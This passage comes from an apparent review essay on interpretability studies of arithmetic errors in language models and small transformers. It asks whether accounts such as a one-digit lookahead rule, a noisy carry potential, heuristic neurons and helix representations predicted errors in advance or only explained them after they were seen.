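The two descriptions imply different failure rates on random five-digit sums. The 2023 pseudocode fails when two neighbouring columns each sum to 9 and a carry reaches them, which happens 1.35% of the time. The newer description, which answers 0901, fails on every cascade, or about 17% of the time. When Quirke and colleagues retrained the one-layer network, it got 12,621 questions in a million wrong, or 1.26%. If those questions were random, the pseudocode's rate is close and the newer description predicts more than ten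 times too many errors. The match supports the pseudocode because writing it didn't require knowing that failure rate, but it doesn't change how the 2023 work is coded.

### The one-digit lookahead rule

Baeumel and colleagues studied language models that had learned arithmetic as part of their general training. They first had the models add between two and eleven three-digit numbers, with 5,000 sums for each count. Accuracy fell sharply as the sums got longer. Mistral-7B, for example, got 93% of the sums of two numbers right but only 42% of the sums of four.

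They then trained the probes described earlier, which read digits of the answer from the model's activations just before it writes the first digit. In Mistral and Gemma, which write one digit at a time, the probes could easily read the hundreds digit and could partly read the tens digit. They got the units digit right less than 24% of the time in every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. Baeumel and colleagues concluded that these models use no digits to the right of the tens column when they write the hundreds digit.

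This inference has a gap. To write the hundreds digit, a model needs only one fact about the units column, which is whether it produces a carry. The model might represent the carry without representing the units digit of the answer, and the probes did not test for the carry. The probing result therefore makes a lookahead of one digit plausible, but most of the support has to come from the later tests.

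Suppose the model is adding *k* numbers and the digits in the next column to the right sum to *t*. The carry into that column could be anything from 0 to *c*max, where *c*max is 9*k*/10 rounded down. The carry out of it is therefore at least *t*/10 and at most (*t* + *c*max)/10, both rounded down. According to the rule, the model picks one of these two values with equal probability.

With two numbers, *c*max is 1. In 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13, and both 13/10 and 14/10 round down to 1, so the model writes the correct hundreds digit, 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9. Here 9/10 rounds down to 0 but 10/10 is 1, and the model gets the hundreds digit right half the time.

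With four numbers, *c*max is 3, so the rule has to guess in many more cases, namely when the tens digits sum to 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 or 29. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, they sum to 28, which could produce a carry of 2 or 3. The units digits sum to 21 and carry 2 to the tens, making 30, so the correct carry is 3. A model that guesses 2 starts its answer with 8 instead of 9.

Baeumel and colleagues calculated that, if every possible column sum is equally likely, the rule gets the first digit right 97.4% of the time when adding two numbers and 87.8% when adding four. The coin toss is an extra assumption, because the probes suggest that the model lacks some information about the units but don't show how it guesses without it.

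### Tests of the rule

Baeumel and colleagues tested the rule in several ways, and the tests differ a good deal in how far they count as advance predictions.

| Test | Order of work | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls as more numbers are added | Accuracy measured, then rule formed | Derived, then tested on data already known |
| Five sets of three-digit sums | Rule formed, then sets built | Derived, then tested on inputs not yet run |
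| Six-digit sums in Llama-3 | Rule and expected outcome stated, then result | Derived, then tested on inputs not yet run |
| Intervention on the tens circuit | Rule formed, then intervention | Silent on natural errors |
| Exact wrong answers such as 391 | Answers seen, then reason given | Explained afterwards |

The paper set out to explain the decline with more numbers, so its account of that decline can't be an advance prediction. It still has some of the value of one, because the rule came from probes on sums of two numbers and extending it to eleven takes only arithmetic. A reader who had never seen the decline could draw the same curve. With eight or more numbers, though, the models did even worse than the rule predicted. The paper suggests, after the fact, that such sums may have been rare in training.

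The five sets are a better test. Each contains 100 sums of two three-digit numbers, and together they cover every way a carry can affect the hundreds digit.

| Kind of sum | Example | Tens digits sum to | According to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 5 | Safe |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 5 | Safe |
| Carry from the units cascades to the hundreds | 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | Coin toss |
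| Tens produce their own carry | 252 + 163 = 415 | 11 | Safe |
| Tens sum to 9, but no carry arrives | 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | Coin toss |

The models that write single digits failed mostly on the two kinds of sum that the rule marks as coin tosses. Mistral, for example, got the hundreds digit right in 77% of the cascades, 71% of the sums in the last row, and all of the sums of the other three kinds. In the last row's 256 + 142, the tens digits add up to 9, so a model that computes the hundreds digit without using the units can't determine whether a carry will reach the hundreds, and it sometimes writes a 4 instead of a 3. Someone who expected only carries to be difficult would have predicted that this sum was easy, because nothing in it carries.

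The models had already answered 5,000 random sums of two numbers, and about a tenth of those had tens digits that summed to 9. The researchers could have noticed the pattern in those answers rather than derived it from the mechanism. The paper doesn't report that they did, and it introduces the five sets after the probes and the rule, so I accept its order of events, though this is a judgement call.

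The test on six-digit sums is the strongest example of deriving failing inputs from a mechanism. Llama-3 writes three digits as one token, and the probes found all three digits in its activations at once. Llama-3 8B also got every three-digit cascade right. If anything, these results suggested that the rule would not apply to the model. Baeumel and colleagues reasoned that the limit might reappear at the boundary between two tokens, so they gave the model six-digit numbers.

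The paper listed its predictions under the heading "Expected Outcomes", before the results. Sums with no carry should be easy, and so should sums such as 111721 + 111435, where the hundreds column produces its own carry into the thousands. But 111382 + 111634 = 223016 should be hard. Its hundreds digits sum to 9, so a carry from the tens passes through to the thousands, and the model may begin with 222 instead of 223. The paper predicted that accuracy would drop at the thousands digit, and it fell sharply there. The prediction could easily have failed, because the kind of input was new and the rule came from models with a different tokenizer.

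The prediction is based on the internals of Mistral and Gemma, because the probes on Llama-3 suggested a longer lookahead. A model that resolves a two-column cascade inside one token also doesn't literally have a lookahead of one. The result fits the narrower claim that Llama-3's lookahead extends only one column past the end of the token it is writing.

The rule does much worse at predicting exact wrong answers. For 246 + 155 = 401, a model that misses the cascade should write 3 in the hundreds. It should then include the carry from the units and write 0 in the tens, which gives 301, but the example Baeumel and colleagues report is 391. For 256 + 142 = 398, a wrongly guessed carry should give 498, but their example is 400. They suggest that after an early mistake, a model picks later digits that bring the answer closer to the correct one. That is plausible, but they added this second mechanism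 after seeing the answers.

### The tens circuit and the two versions of the paper

Before the patching experiment on Gemma-2 9B described earlier, *Modular Arithmetic* had found separate groups of neurons for the hundreds and tens digits, and none for the units. Baeumel and colleagues then patched the tens neurons in layers 28 to 31 in 200 examples. The probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher rose by 48.8 points.

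A shift of about 49 points is large, although the authors chose the threshold they considered optimal for including a neuron. The lack of a units group also fits a lookahead of one. But the changed answers are all induced errors, so the test provides no evidence about natural ones.

The paper dates from February 2025 and appeared at the BlackboxNLP workshop in November. The February version contains the rule, the five sets of sums, and the six-digit test with its expected outcomes. The later version replaces Gemma-7B with two Gemma-2 models and adds Llama-3 70B and the intervention. The intervention was probably added last, because the abstract in the workshop's proceedings doesn't mention it.

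The wording also changed, from a "good predictor" of accuracy on sums of several numbers in the February main text to a "very precise upper bound" in the later text. An upper bound is a safer claim, because only a model that exceeds it counts against it. Gemma-2 9B did slightly exceed it on sums of two numbers, getting 98.8% of first digits right compared with the calculated 97.4%.

The added models are useful because the rule was already public when their results appeared. In February, the authors had listed the behaviour of larger models as an open question. Llama-3 70B later showed the same dip, getting the critical digit right in 48% of the hard sums and 79% of the sums without a carry. But it got 21% to 30% of the digits wrong, depending on their position, in the sums without a carry, which should be easy under the rule. A short lookahead therefore explains only some of its errors. Gemma-2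 9B did better on cascades than the authors expected, and they suggest in a footnote that it tends to write the carry when unsure. This is another explanation after the fact, and it suggests that the coin toss was the weakest part of the rule.

### A noisy carry, and its failure in multiplication

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) explains errors on cascades differently. In this account, the network estimates a continuous quantity, the *carry potential*, and rounds it down to get the carry. The carry potential is Φ = *t*₁/10 + *t*₂/100 + …, where *t*₁ is the sum of the next column to the right, *t*₂ the sum of the one after, and so on. Rounding the exact Φ down gives the correct carry, but the network's estimate includes random noise with standard deviation σ, so it can land on the wrong side of a whole number.

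If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of losing a carry is *Q*(δ/σ), where *Q*(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. The chance of adding a false carry is *Q*((1 − δ)/σ), and for small σ the error rate is the sum of the two. With an illustrative σ of 0.1, Φ for the hundreds digit of 147 + 293 is 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40, and the error rate is about 3 in 100,000. For 147 + 255, Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, and the error rate is about 42%.

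So far the noisy account agrees with the lookahead rule, but the two differ on other sums. In 150 + 250, the tens sum to 10 and produce a carry whatever the units are, so the lookahead rule predicts a correct hundreds digit. The sum's carry potential is exactly 1, so the noisy account predicts an error half of the time. Researchers could test these predictions using only a network's answers.

The amount of noise, σ, is a free parameter, so I classify the account as fitted to observed errors. The claim that errors cluster near whole numbers can be tested without knowing σ, and *The Shape of Addition* finds the same pattern in sums of four and five numbers. The account would move up a class if someone set σ using sums of two numbers, then used it to correctly predict the error rates for sums of five.

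In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested the account on multiplication, which can be done as a series of additions. They ran Qwen3.5-2B, a small model that writes one digit at a time, on all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers and compared its errors with the carry potential. The errors did not follow the expected pattern. Even with σ fitted to the new data, the curve had an *R*² of −1.74, a worse fit than a flat line at the average error rate.

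They fitted σ again, so this too counts as a fitted account, and its failure is more telling because it failed even after the refit. It is also one of the few published cases in this literature where an error account was tested on a new kind of input and failed. Bolton and colleagues had posed the transfer as an open question, so they had not firmly endorsed the prediction. They suggest that multiplication mixes too many partial products for a clean pattern, and that the carry potential, which reaches 17 in 99 × 99, varies far more.

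The errors showed a different pattern. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one (both odd or both even) in 92.7% of 3,542 cases. Only four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity, so picking a wrong digit at random would match about 44% of the time. The paper connects this to earlier findings that language models represent numbers with periodic waves, which could preserve parity while losing the exact digit.

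Bolton and colleagues offer this explanation after the fact, and their own comparison between models is evidence against it. They cite work that found such waves across model families, yet the wrong tens digits of Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B matched the pattern only 45% and 44% of the time. If all these models have the waves, something else must explain why the pattern shows up only in Qwen models. Bolton and colleagues point out that the other two models were so inaccurate that they may have been close to guessing.

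### Other candidates

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) also concerns multiplication. A small transformer learned to multiply four-digit numbers with 89% accuracy when there were spaces between the digits, and 1% when there were not. Most of its remaining errors were off by one. According to the paper, the network may have got a carry wrong by one, or it may have output a neighbouring digit because it represents digits as points on a circle. Both explanations imply the same errors, so the errors don't show which is correct. Both were also proposed after the errors were observed, so the account counts as explained afterwards.

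*Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) reports that models that add almost perfectly often leave out the minus sign when the answer to a subtraction is negative. Probes suggest that the sign is encoded in the activations but does not reliably reach the output. This narrows down where the failure happens but does not predict which negative answers will lose their sign.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, come closer to a usable prediction. They found that a few attention heads in the middle layers control the carry and that each head handles carries of different lengths. They say models fail on long sums because none of these heads attends to the whole sequence. Researchers could use this account to list carry cascades that are too long for any head. As it stands, the account explains a weakness that was already well known, so it too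 counts as an explanation after the fact.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), by contrast, uses probes that detect errors but don't predict them in advance. The probes decode two digits from the model's activations on three-digit sums: the one the model is about to write and the correct one. Together, these indicate whether the model will be wrong.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses a formula for how accuracy changes with task length, and doesn't identify a circuit. On plain addition, the formula worked for Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro. The authors guessed that Gemini Pro might use different algorithms for different lengths. If so, forcing it to use a single algorithm should make the formula work. They wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the models to split the numbers into lists of digits and work through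 them step by step. With this prompt, the accuracy of all three models followed the formula.

This sequence is closer to advance prediction than most of the work on circuits, because the authors used a failure to guess at the computation and then tested a consequence of that guess. I still code it as fitted and based on behaviour, because it concerns the shape of a curve rather than particular sums. The new prompt also made the models write out their working, which could have smoothed Gemini Pro's errors even if the model had used one algorithm throughout.

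## Accounts that explained errors already observed

Researchers also start from a set of wrong answers and infer a mechanism that would produce them. Those errors are weak evidence for an account built to explain them, but several well-known accounts of arithmetic also imply a good deal about other errors that the researchers never tested.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models do arithmetic by an algorithm or from memory, and concluded that they do neither. They mainly studied Llama-3 8B, on questions such as 226 − 68 whose answer is a single token. They patched individual neurons in the MLP blocks and found that about 200 per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce the right answers. Each neuron becomes active on certain inputs and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, which raises the scores,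 or *logits*, of some answer tokens. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely answer.

One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to an even first number, to an answer with a 5 in the tens place, or to two equal numbers. No single rule of this kind gives the answer to 226 − 68, but several favour sets of numbers that include 158, and together they give 158 the most support. Nikankin and colleagues call this a *bag of heuristics*. An automated search matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule.

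For each question, the researchers worked out which rules should apply and disabled the neurons that implement them. Accuracy fell much further than when they disabled the same number of neurons that implement unrelated rules. They used their account to predict which neurons each question would depend on, but they induced the errors themselves by disabling neurons.

The intact model gets 97% of additions right, but only 84% of multiplications. To explain these errors, Nikankin and colleagues tested two hypotheses on 50 questions the model answered correctly and 50 it got wrong. The first was that the model had too few heuristic neurons for the questions it got wrong. Those questions had more heuristic neurons on average, so the results did not support this hypothesis. The second was that the neurons promote the right answer too weakly, either because some stay inactive on inputs that fit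 their rule or because their output vectors give that answer a low logit. Consistent with this, the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly higher for the questions the model answered correctly.

The paper deserves credit for including a hypothesis that could fail and did. The surviving explanation is weaker than it looks. A model gives a wrong answer when another token has a higher logit than the correct one, so some shortfall in support for the correct answer is close to the definition of an error. The measurement also leaves out the competing tokens, so it can't show why, for example, a model would answer 148 instead of 158. It also uses each neuron's activation on the question itself, so researchers have to run the model before they can apply it.

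The correct and incorrect answers being compared may also differ in their mix of operations. The questions used numbers from 0 to 300, and the published accuracies imply that division accounted for about 57% of the model's errors on them, compared with 38% of its correct answers. The model uses partly different neurons for different operations, so unless the two samples had the same mix, some of the difference between them may reflect division rather than failure.

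I would class this as an error explained afterwards, but the account contains nearly everything needed to predict such errors in advance. Each classified neuron has a stated rule and a readable output vector. Without running the model, researchers could add up the support for every candidate answer to every question, then list the questions where a wrong answer has the most support, along with that answer. This would have been a good test because the predictions might have been wrong, since a neuron counts as following a rule even if only 60% of its strongest inputs fit.

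Nikankin and colleagues also examined snapshots of Pythia-6.9B taken every 10,000 training steps and found that neurons acquire their rules gradually. Each snapshot is in effect another network with its own errors. When a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 appears, the model's accuracy should improve more on questions with answers in that range than on others. They could have used the snapshots to test this.

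### The same neurons in symbols, code and words

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, used problems that a model solved in one format but not in another to test whether the heuristic neurons are specific to a format. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as bare symbols, Python code and word problems. Out of 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3 8B got 1,899 right in symbols and 2,442 right in code, so it got at least 543 right in code but wrong in symbols.

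For each format, Naganna and colleagues found the most important neurons in the later layers, then kept those shared by all three. Disabling the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect. The shared neurons also tended to follow similar types of rule in each format, although only 31% had exactly the same set of types in all three.

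They then copied the shared neurons' activations from a format where the model had succeeded into one where it had failed. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit, and that failures mostly come from the state of that circuit.

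This is good evidence that the rest of the network can still produce the right answer in the failing format. But the copied activations came from a run in which the model had already computed the answer, and these late neurons help to write it, so the repair may just copy the answer across. The repair doesn't show what put the neurons in the wrong state, and it gives no way to identify the 543 multiplications in advance, so it too explains the errors only after the fact.

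If the same neurons do the arithmetic in every format, one might expect a model that gets a problem wrong in both symbols and words to give the same wrong answer in each. Checking this would have required only the models' answers. Both studies also chose their neurons using only questions that the model got right. This common way to reduce noise can miss components that matter mainly when the model answers incorrectly.

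### Errors that are close in digits but far in value

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from models' wrong answers. They tested Llama-3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers and found that most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, which was often not the units digit. Their example is 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, for which models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834.

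They also asked the model which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in one digit. It was wrong on 6% of the pairs that differed in the units, 3% of those that differed in the tens, and 8% of those that differed in the hundreds. If the model compared the numbers' values, a difference of 100 or more should have been the easiest to detect.

Levy and Geva inferred that models represent each digit separately, and then looked for the digits in the activations. Their probes placed each digit on a circle, so that 9 comes next to 0. On numbers up to 2,000, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama-3 8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. A probe for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time. The digit representations also had some causal effect on the output. When the researchers moved a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, the model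 produced exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half.

In this study, a pattern of errors led to the new claim that the network represents numbers digit by digit, which probes then supported. The claim correctly predicted what the probes would find, but it explained the errors only after they had been observed. Digit-by-digit representations also don't imply errors, since a network that never made a mistake could have them too.

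The account could still have predicted more about the errors. Levy and Geva suggest that the model behaves as if it had misread one of the digits in the question, which differs from getting a carry wrong. In their example, the hundreds digits sum to 7, so no wrong carry could produce an answer like 633. Counting the errors that no carry could produce would show how often the misreading hypothesis is needed. The circles provide another test. If noise pushes a digit around its circle, the model should confuse 9 with 0 about as often as 4 with 5.

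### The helix account and errors of ten

GPT-J's errors in two-digit addition also tend to preserve the units digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that a model represents a number *a* by its size, along a straight line, and by its position on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position on a circle of period *T* is (cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)). The numbers 7, 17 and 27 therefore share a point on the circle of period 10. The line and circles together form a generalised *helix*. To add *b*, the model rotates each position by the angle for *b*, like moving the hand of a clock.

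In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices to the last token, MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations for *a* with values calculated from the helix, the replacements kept most of the effect of the original activations. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and the evidence for the whole procedure is weaker in Llama-3.1 8B.

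They argued against a simpler mechanism by comparing the error rate it implies with GPT-J's known results. A straight line fits GPT-J's representations of numbers with an *R*² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. But they calculated that adding along this line would give the right answer to fewer than 20% of sums below 100, whereas GPT-J gets more than 80% of them right.

GPT-J got 19.5% of the 10,000 sums wrong. Of the wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark rejected the explanation that the model drops carries. If it did, answers that are 10 too low should come mainly from sums whose units digits add up to 10 or more, but such sums were not significantly more common among these answers than among the other errors.

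This is the most informative part of their error analysis. They thought of dropped carries after seeing the size of the errors, but the idea also had a consequence for the units digits that they hadn't used. The figures imply that at least 440 answers were 10 too low, enough to reveal a strong link with carrying. Dropped carries could still cause a minority of the errors.

They then looked at how GPT-J turns the helix into an answer. Its final logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer also score highly. The logits tend to decline as the numbers get larger, which would explain why answers are more often too low than too high. This explanation is plausible, but the final logits already determine the answer, so it mostly describes the same errors in more detail, and I'd class the errors as explained afterwards rather than predicted.

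Researchers could have used the helix to predict errors of 10 before anyone had seen one. On a circle of period *T*, the similarity between two numbers that differ by *d* is cos(2π*d*/*T*), which is 1 if they share a point and −1 if they are on opposite sides. The table adds up the similarities on the four circles with equal weight, a simplification because GPT-J's circles differ in size.

| Answer wrong by | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
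|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 5 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 3.31 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

An answer that is wrong by 10 is much more similar to the correct one than an answer that is wrong by 1. The circles can't distinguish numbers 100 apart, so errors of 100 should also be common unless the straight line prevents them. This second prediction is riskier and therefore a better test. The account predicts which wrong answers to expect, but not which sums will fail.

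The circle determines which numbers count as neighbours. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, the circle holds single digits, so a small slip gives an error of 1. That network's remaining errors are concentrated in two columns near the middle of the answer. Long multiplication has the most partial products to add there, so a task-only baseline could have predicted their location.

### A curve fitted to carry errors

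The noisy-carry account in *The Shape of Addition* includes a formula for the error rate. Its main data are Qwen3-4B's answers to 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The researchers stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so that one error could not cause others in the data.

The paper's sample error shows how the account works. Asked for 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401, the model wrote 1315289000060 instead of 1315288899060. The first wrong digit is in the millions column, where 7 + 9 + 2 = 18, so the digit should be 8 without a carry and 9 with a carry of 1. The last six digits of the three numbers add up to 899,060, which is less than a million, so there is no carry. The carry potential Φ is this total divided by a million, or about 0.899. It rounds down to 0, but an estimate that is too high by 0.101 or more rounds down to 1.

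The error formula follows from this picture. The network loses a carry if the noise lowers its estimate by more than δ, the part of Φ after the decimal point, and adds a false one if the noise raises it by at least 1 − δ. For noise with standard deviation σ, the two chances add up to the error rate:

*P*(error | Φ) = *Q*(δ/σ) + *Q*((1 − δ)/σ)

The formula ignores carries that are wrong by more than 1, which are very unlikely when σ is small. The error rate is 50% when Φ is a whole number. With σ = 0.05, the rate falls to about 2% when Φ is 0.1 away from a whole number, and to practically zero when Φ is halfway between two whole numbers. A graph of the error rate against Φ therefore has narrow peaks at the whole numbers and flat stretches in between.

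For the sample error, the formula gives a failure rate of about 2%. The lookahead rule treats the same digit as safe, because the next column sums to 7 and can't produce a carry even if it receives a carry of 2. One example chosen by the researchers isn't enough to show which account is better.

Fitting the curve to Qwen3-4B's errors gives σ ≈ 0.05 and an *R*² of 0.80. The fit includes only digits that were wrong by 1, which made up 93% of the 705 errors at the fifth digit. The formula could not have produced the excluded errors. The fitted σ sets the width of the peaks but not their positions.

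The same shape appears in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3 4B, with an *R*² of at least 0.70. In Qwen3-4B, though, σ rises to 0.12 when the model adds four numbers and 0.25 when it adds five, and the account has no rule for this increase. Applying the σ fitted to sums of three numbers to sums of five would have predicted about a fifth of the errors that the refitted curve gives.

The fitted σ also implies an overall error rate. When the numbers are random, δ is spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so the formula gives an average error rate of about 0.8σ, or 4% of digits. About ten digits in each answer can receive a carry, so roughly two-thirds of the answers should be completely right. On the researchers' test data, Qwen3-4B got only 28% completely right. Some of this gap may come from the first and last digits, where *The Shape of Addition* reports a different pattern, or from noise that varies between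 columns. But the formula seems to predict where errors occur better than how many there are.

Two of the account's claims also conflict. In Qwen3-4B's final layer, the activations for the ten digits form a sequence with 0 and 9 far apart, and the researchers suggest that this distance discourages slips between 9 and 0. But the formula depends only on Φ, so it gives the same error rate whether a wrong carry would turn 4 into 5 or 9 into 0. Comparing the error rates of these columns would show which claim is right, and the dataset already contained the answers needed to do so. The circles that Levy and Geva found in other models, at earlier layers, would make 9 and 0 easy to confuse.

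Multiplication remains a problem for the account. Bolton and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as the amount of carrying increased in almost every size of product they tested, so carries evidently make multiplication harder. But the distance from a whole number did not predict the errors.

### Steering and correcting the carry

*The Shape of Addition* also tested consequences of its account that had not been fitted to the data. If the network represents the carry as a position along a line, moving its activations along that line should change the digit it writes, and activations near a boundary should need the smallest push. The paper used columns whose digits add up to a number ending in 3, so that a carry of 1 gives a 4 and a carry of 2 gives a 5. It calculated the direction from the average activation for a correct 4 to the average for a correct 5, and moved the activations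 of four examples along it.

| Carry potential | Correct digit | Digit written | Push needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | +0.5 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | −0.1 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | +0.3 |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |

The two errors changed under smaller pushes than the two correct digits, as the account implies. But the direction points from one output digit to another in the last layer, just before the model chooses between them. If the model only weakly preferred 4 to 5, a small push would change its answer to 5 whether the carry or something else had made the preference weak. Four examples also can't establish much about the general relationship.

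The correction method provides better evidence. One probe reads the last digit of the column's sum from the activations, and another reads the carry potential. The method replaces the digit the model is about to write if it doesn't fit the two readings, allowing a tolerance of 0.1 in the potential. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. It corrected about 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the correct ones unchanged.

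To find where the errors came from, the researchers gave the method one of the two true values and had it read the other from the activations. With no tolerance, the method got 86.7% of digits right when it read both values, 90.5% when given the true column sum, and 96.0% when given the true carry. The carry therefore seems to be the main source of error, as the account holds, and this result does not depend on the curve fit.

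The two-probe method doesn't show that *noise* causes the errors. A simpler probe, which read the correct digit directly and replaced the model's answer with it, got 89.1% right on Qwen3-4B and did slightly better than the two-probe method on Qwen3-8B. Both methods detect errors rather than predict them.

### Error classes in frontier models

Bie and colleagues gave each model 100 two-number addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits, asked for only the answer, and sorted the errors into classes. Their study is a useful contrast because they did not look inside any network.

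In a *misalignment* error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For 555555 + 123456, a shift of one place gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if its first six digits match the sum produced by a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would meet this criterion about 0.002% of the time.

A *close-carry* error is a mistake on a borderline carry. The first wrong digit is 1 too high when the column to its right sums to 9, or 1 too low when that column sums to 10, including any carry into that column. For example, an answer to 11 + 19 that begins with a 2 is a close-carry error, because the units sum to 10 and the model has left out the carry.

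| Model | Errors in the two classes | More common class | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Close carry | Up to three |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Misalignment | Up to three |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | Misalignment | One |

Stronger models have since replaced all three, and they may have different weaknesses. The percentages measure how well the classes describe the errors, which is different from explaining them. A researcher can class an answer as misaligned only after seeing it.

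The close-carry class fits the noisy-carry account surprisingly well. In a sum of two numbers, a column that sums to 9, including any incoming carry, gives the next digit a carry potential from 0.9 up to 1, while a column that sums to 10 gives one from 1 up to 1.1. Close carries are therefore the cases around the peak in the error curve, and Bie and colleagues found that these errors were much more frequent than other combinations. Nobody used these data to fit the curve, so they give the account some independent support.

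They support the lookahead rule less clearly, because the close-carry class combines two cases that the rule treats differently. A column can sum to 10 because its own digits do, which the rule treats as safe, or because its digits sum to 9 and a carry comes in, which the rule treats as a 50/50 guess. Separating these cases would directly test the two accounts against each other, at least in models that write one digit per token.

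### The period of three and independent errors

GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits in the numbers was a multiple of three. Numbers of other lengths end in a shorter token, which Bie and colleagues suggest makes misalignment more likely. They noticed the pattern in GPT-5 first, then checked whether the rate of misalignment in other models also varied with a period of three digits. It did in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also seem to use three-digit tokens, but not in the models that use single-digit tokens.

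The comparison across models comes closer to a prediction than the original explanation does, because the tokenizer hypothesis implied which models should show the pattern. It isn't clear how much of the pattern the group had seen before making the comparison, since they already had the answers. Tokenization also isn't the whole cause of misalignment, because the single-digit models tended to make more of these errors overall.

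Bie and colleagues proposed that a model makes an error at each close carry independently, with the same probability *p*, so it makes no errors on *n* close carries with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits, and kept those that the model either answered correctly or got wrong with a close-carry error. For each model, they set *p* to match the overall error rate on these sums.

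Suppose a model gets 20% of the sums with 15 close carries right. If the chance of an error is *p* at each close carry, then (1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.2, so *p* is about 10%. The first error should fall on the first close carry in about 10% of the sums and on the last in about 2%, which is *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁴. The overall accuracy matches automatically because *p* is calculated from it, but the positions of the first errors could have been quite different from those predicted. They matched the prediction fairly closely, especially in Gemma 3 27B. Several other models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, which fits their generally higher accuracy on the final digits of an answer.

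This account was fitted to behaviour, and it could have made a stricter prediction without new parameters. With *p* fixed at the 10% estimated from sums with 15 close carries, the model in the example should get about 58% of sums with five close carries right and about 4% of sums with 30, leaving aside other kinds of error.

The noisy-carry account is incompatible with the assumption that every close carry is equally risky. With σ = 0.05, the error rate is 50% at a carry potential of exactly 1 but only about 4% at 1.09, although both count as close carries. Sorting Bie and colleagues' close carries by the digits further to the right would show whether the risk varies this way.

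## How many accounts predicted errors, explained them, or did neither

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many accounts of neural-network arithmetic predicted errors, so this section's tally of 27 studies is original. On a strict reading, one study predicted errors, by deriving failing inputs from a mechanism and then testing a kind of input for which the researchers had no results. On a lenient reading, three did. About eleven only explained errors that the researchers had already seen, and ten made no claim about natural errors.

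The nearest published audit is about interpretability in general. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked, among other things, whether ten well-known papers included a test that could have shown their causal claims to be false. None included a full test, and three included a partial one. None of the ten concerns arithmetic errors, and Lin and Liu chose them to support an argument, so the result isn't an estimate for the field. The audit also suggests that this sort of coding has limited reliability. Two people who independently coded 30 papers from titles and abstracts agreed on this question 77% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect).

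I found the 27 studies through keyword searches on arithmetic mechanisms and arithmetic errors, and in the related-work sections of the papers those searches returned. Each makes a claim about how a network answers or checks arithmetic questions, or why it gets them wrong. I left out studies that only compare tokenizers, prompts or training data, and studies that only score circuits found automatically.

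### Silent accounts with almost no errors to explain

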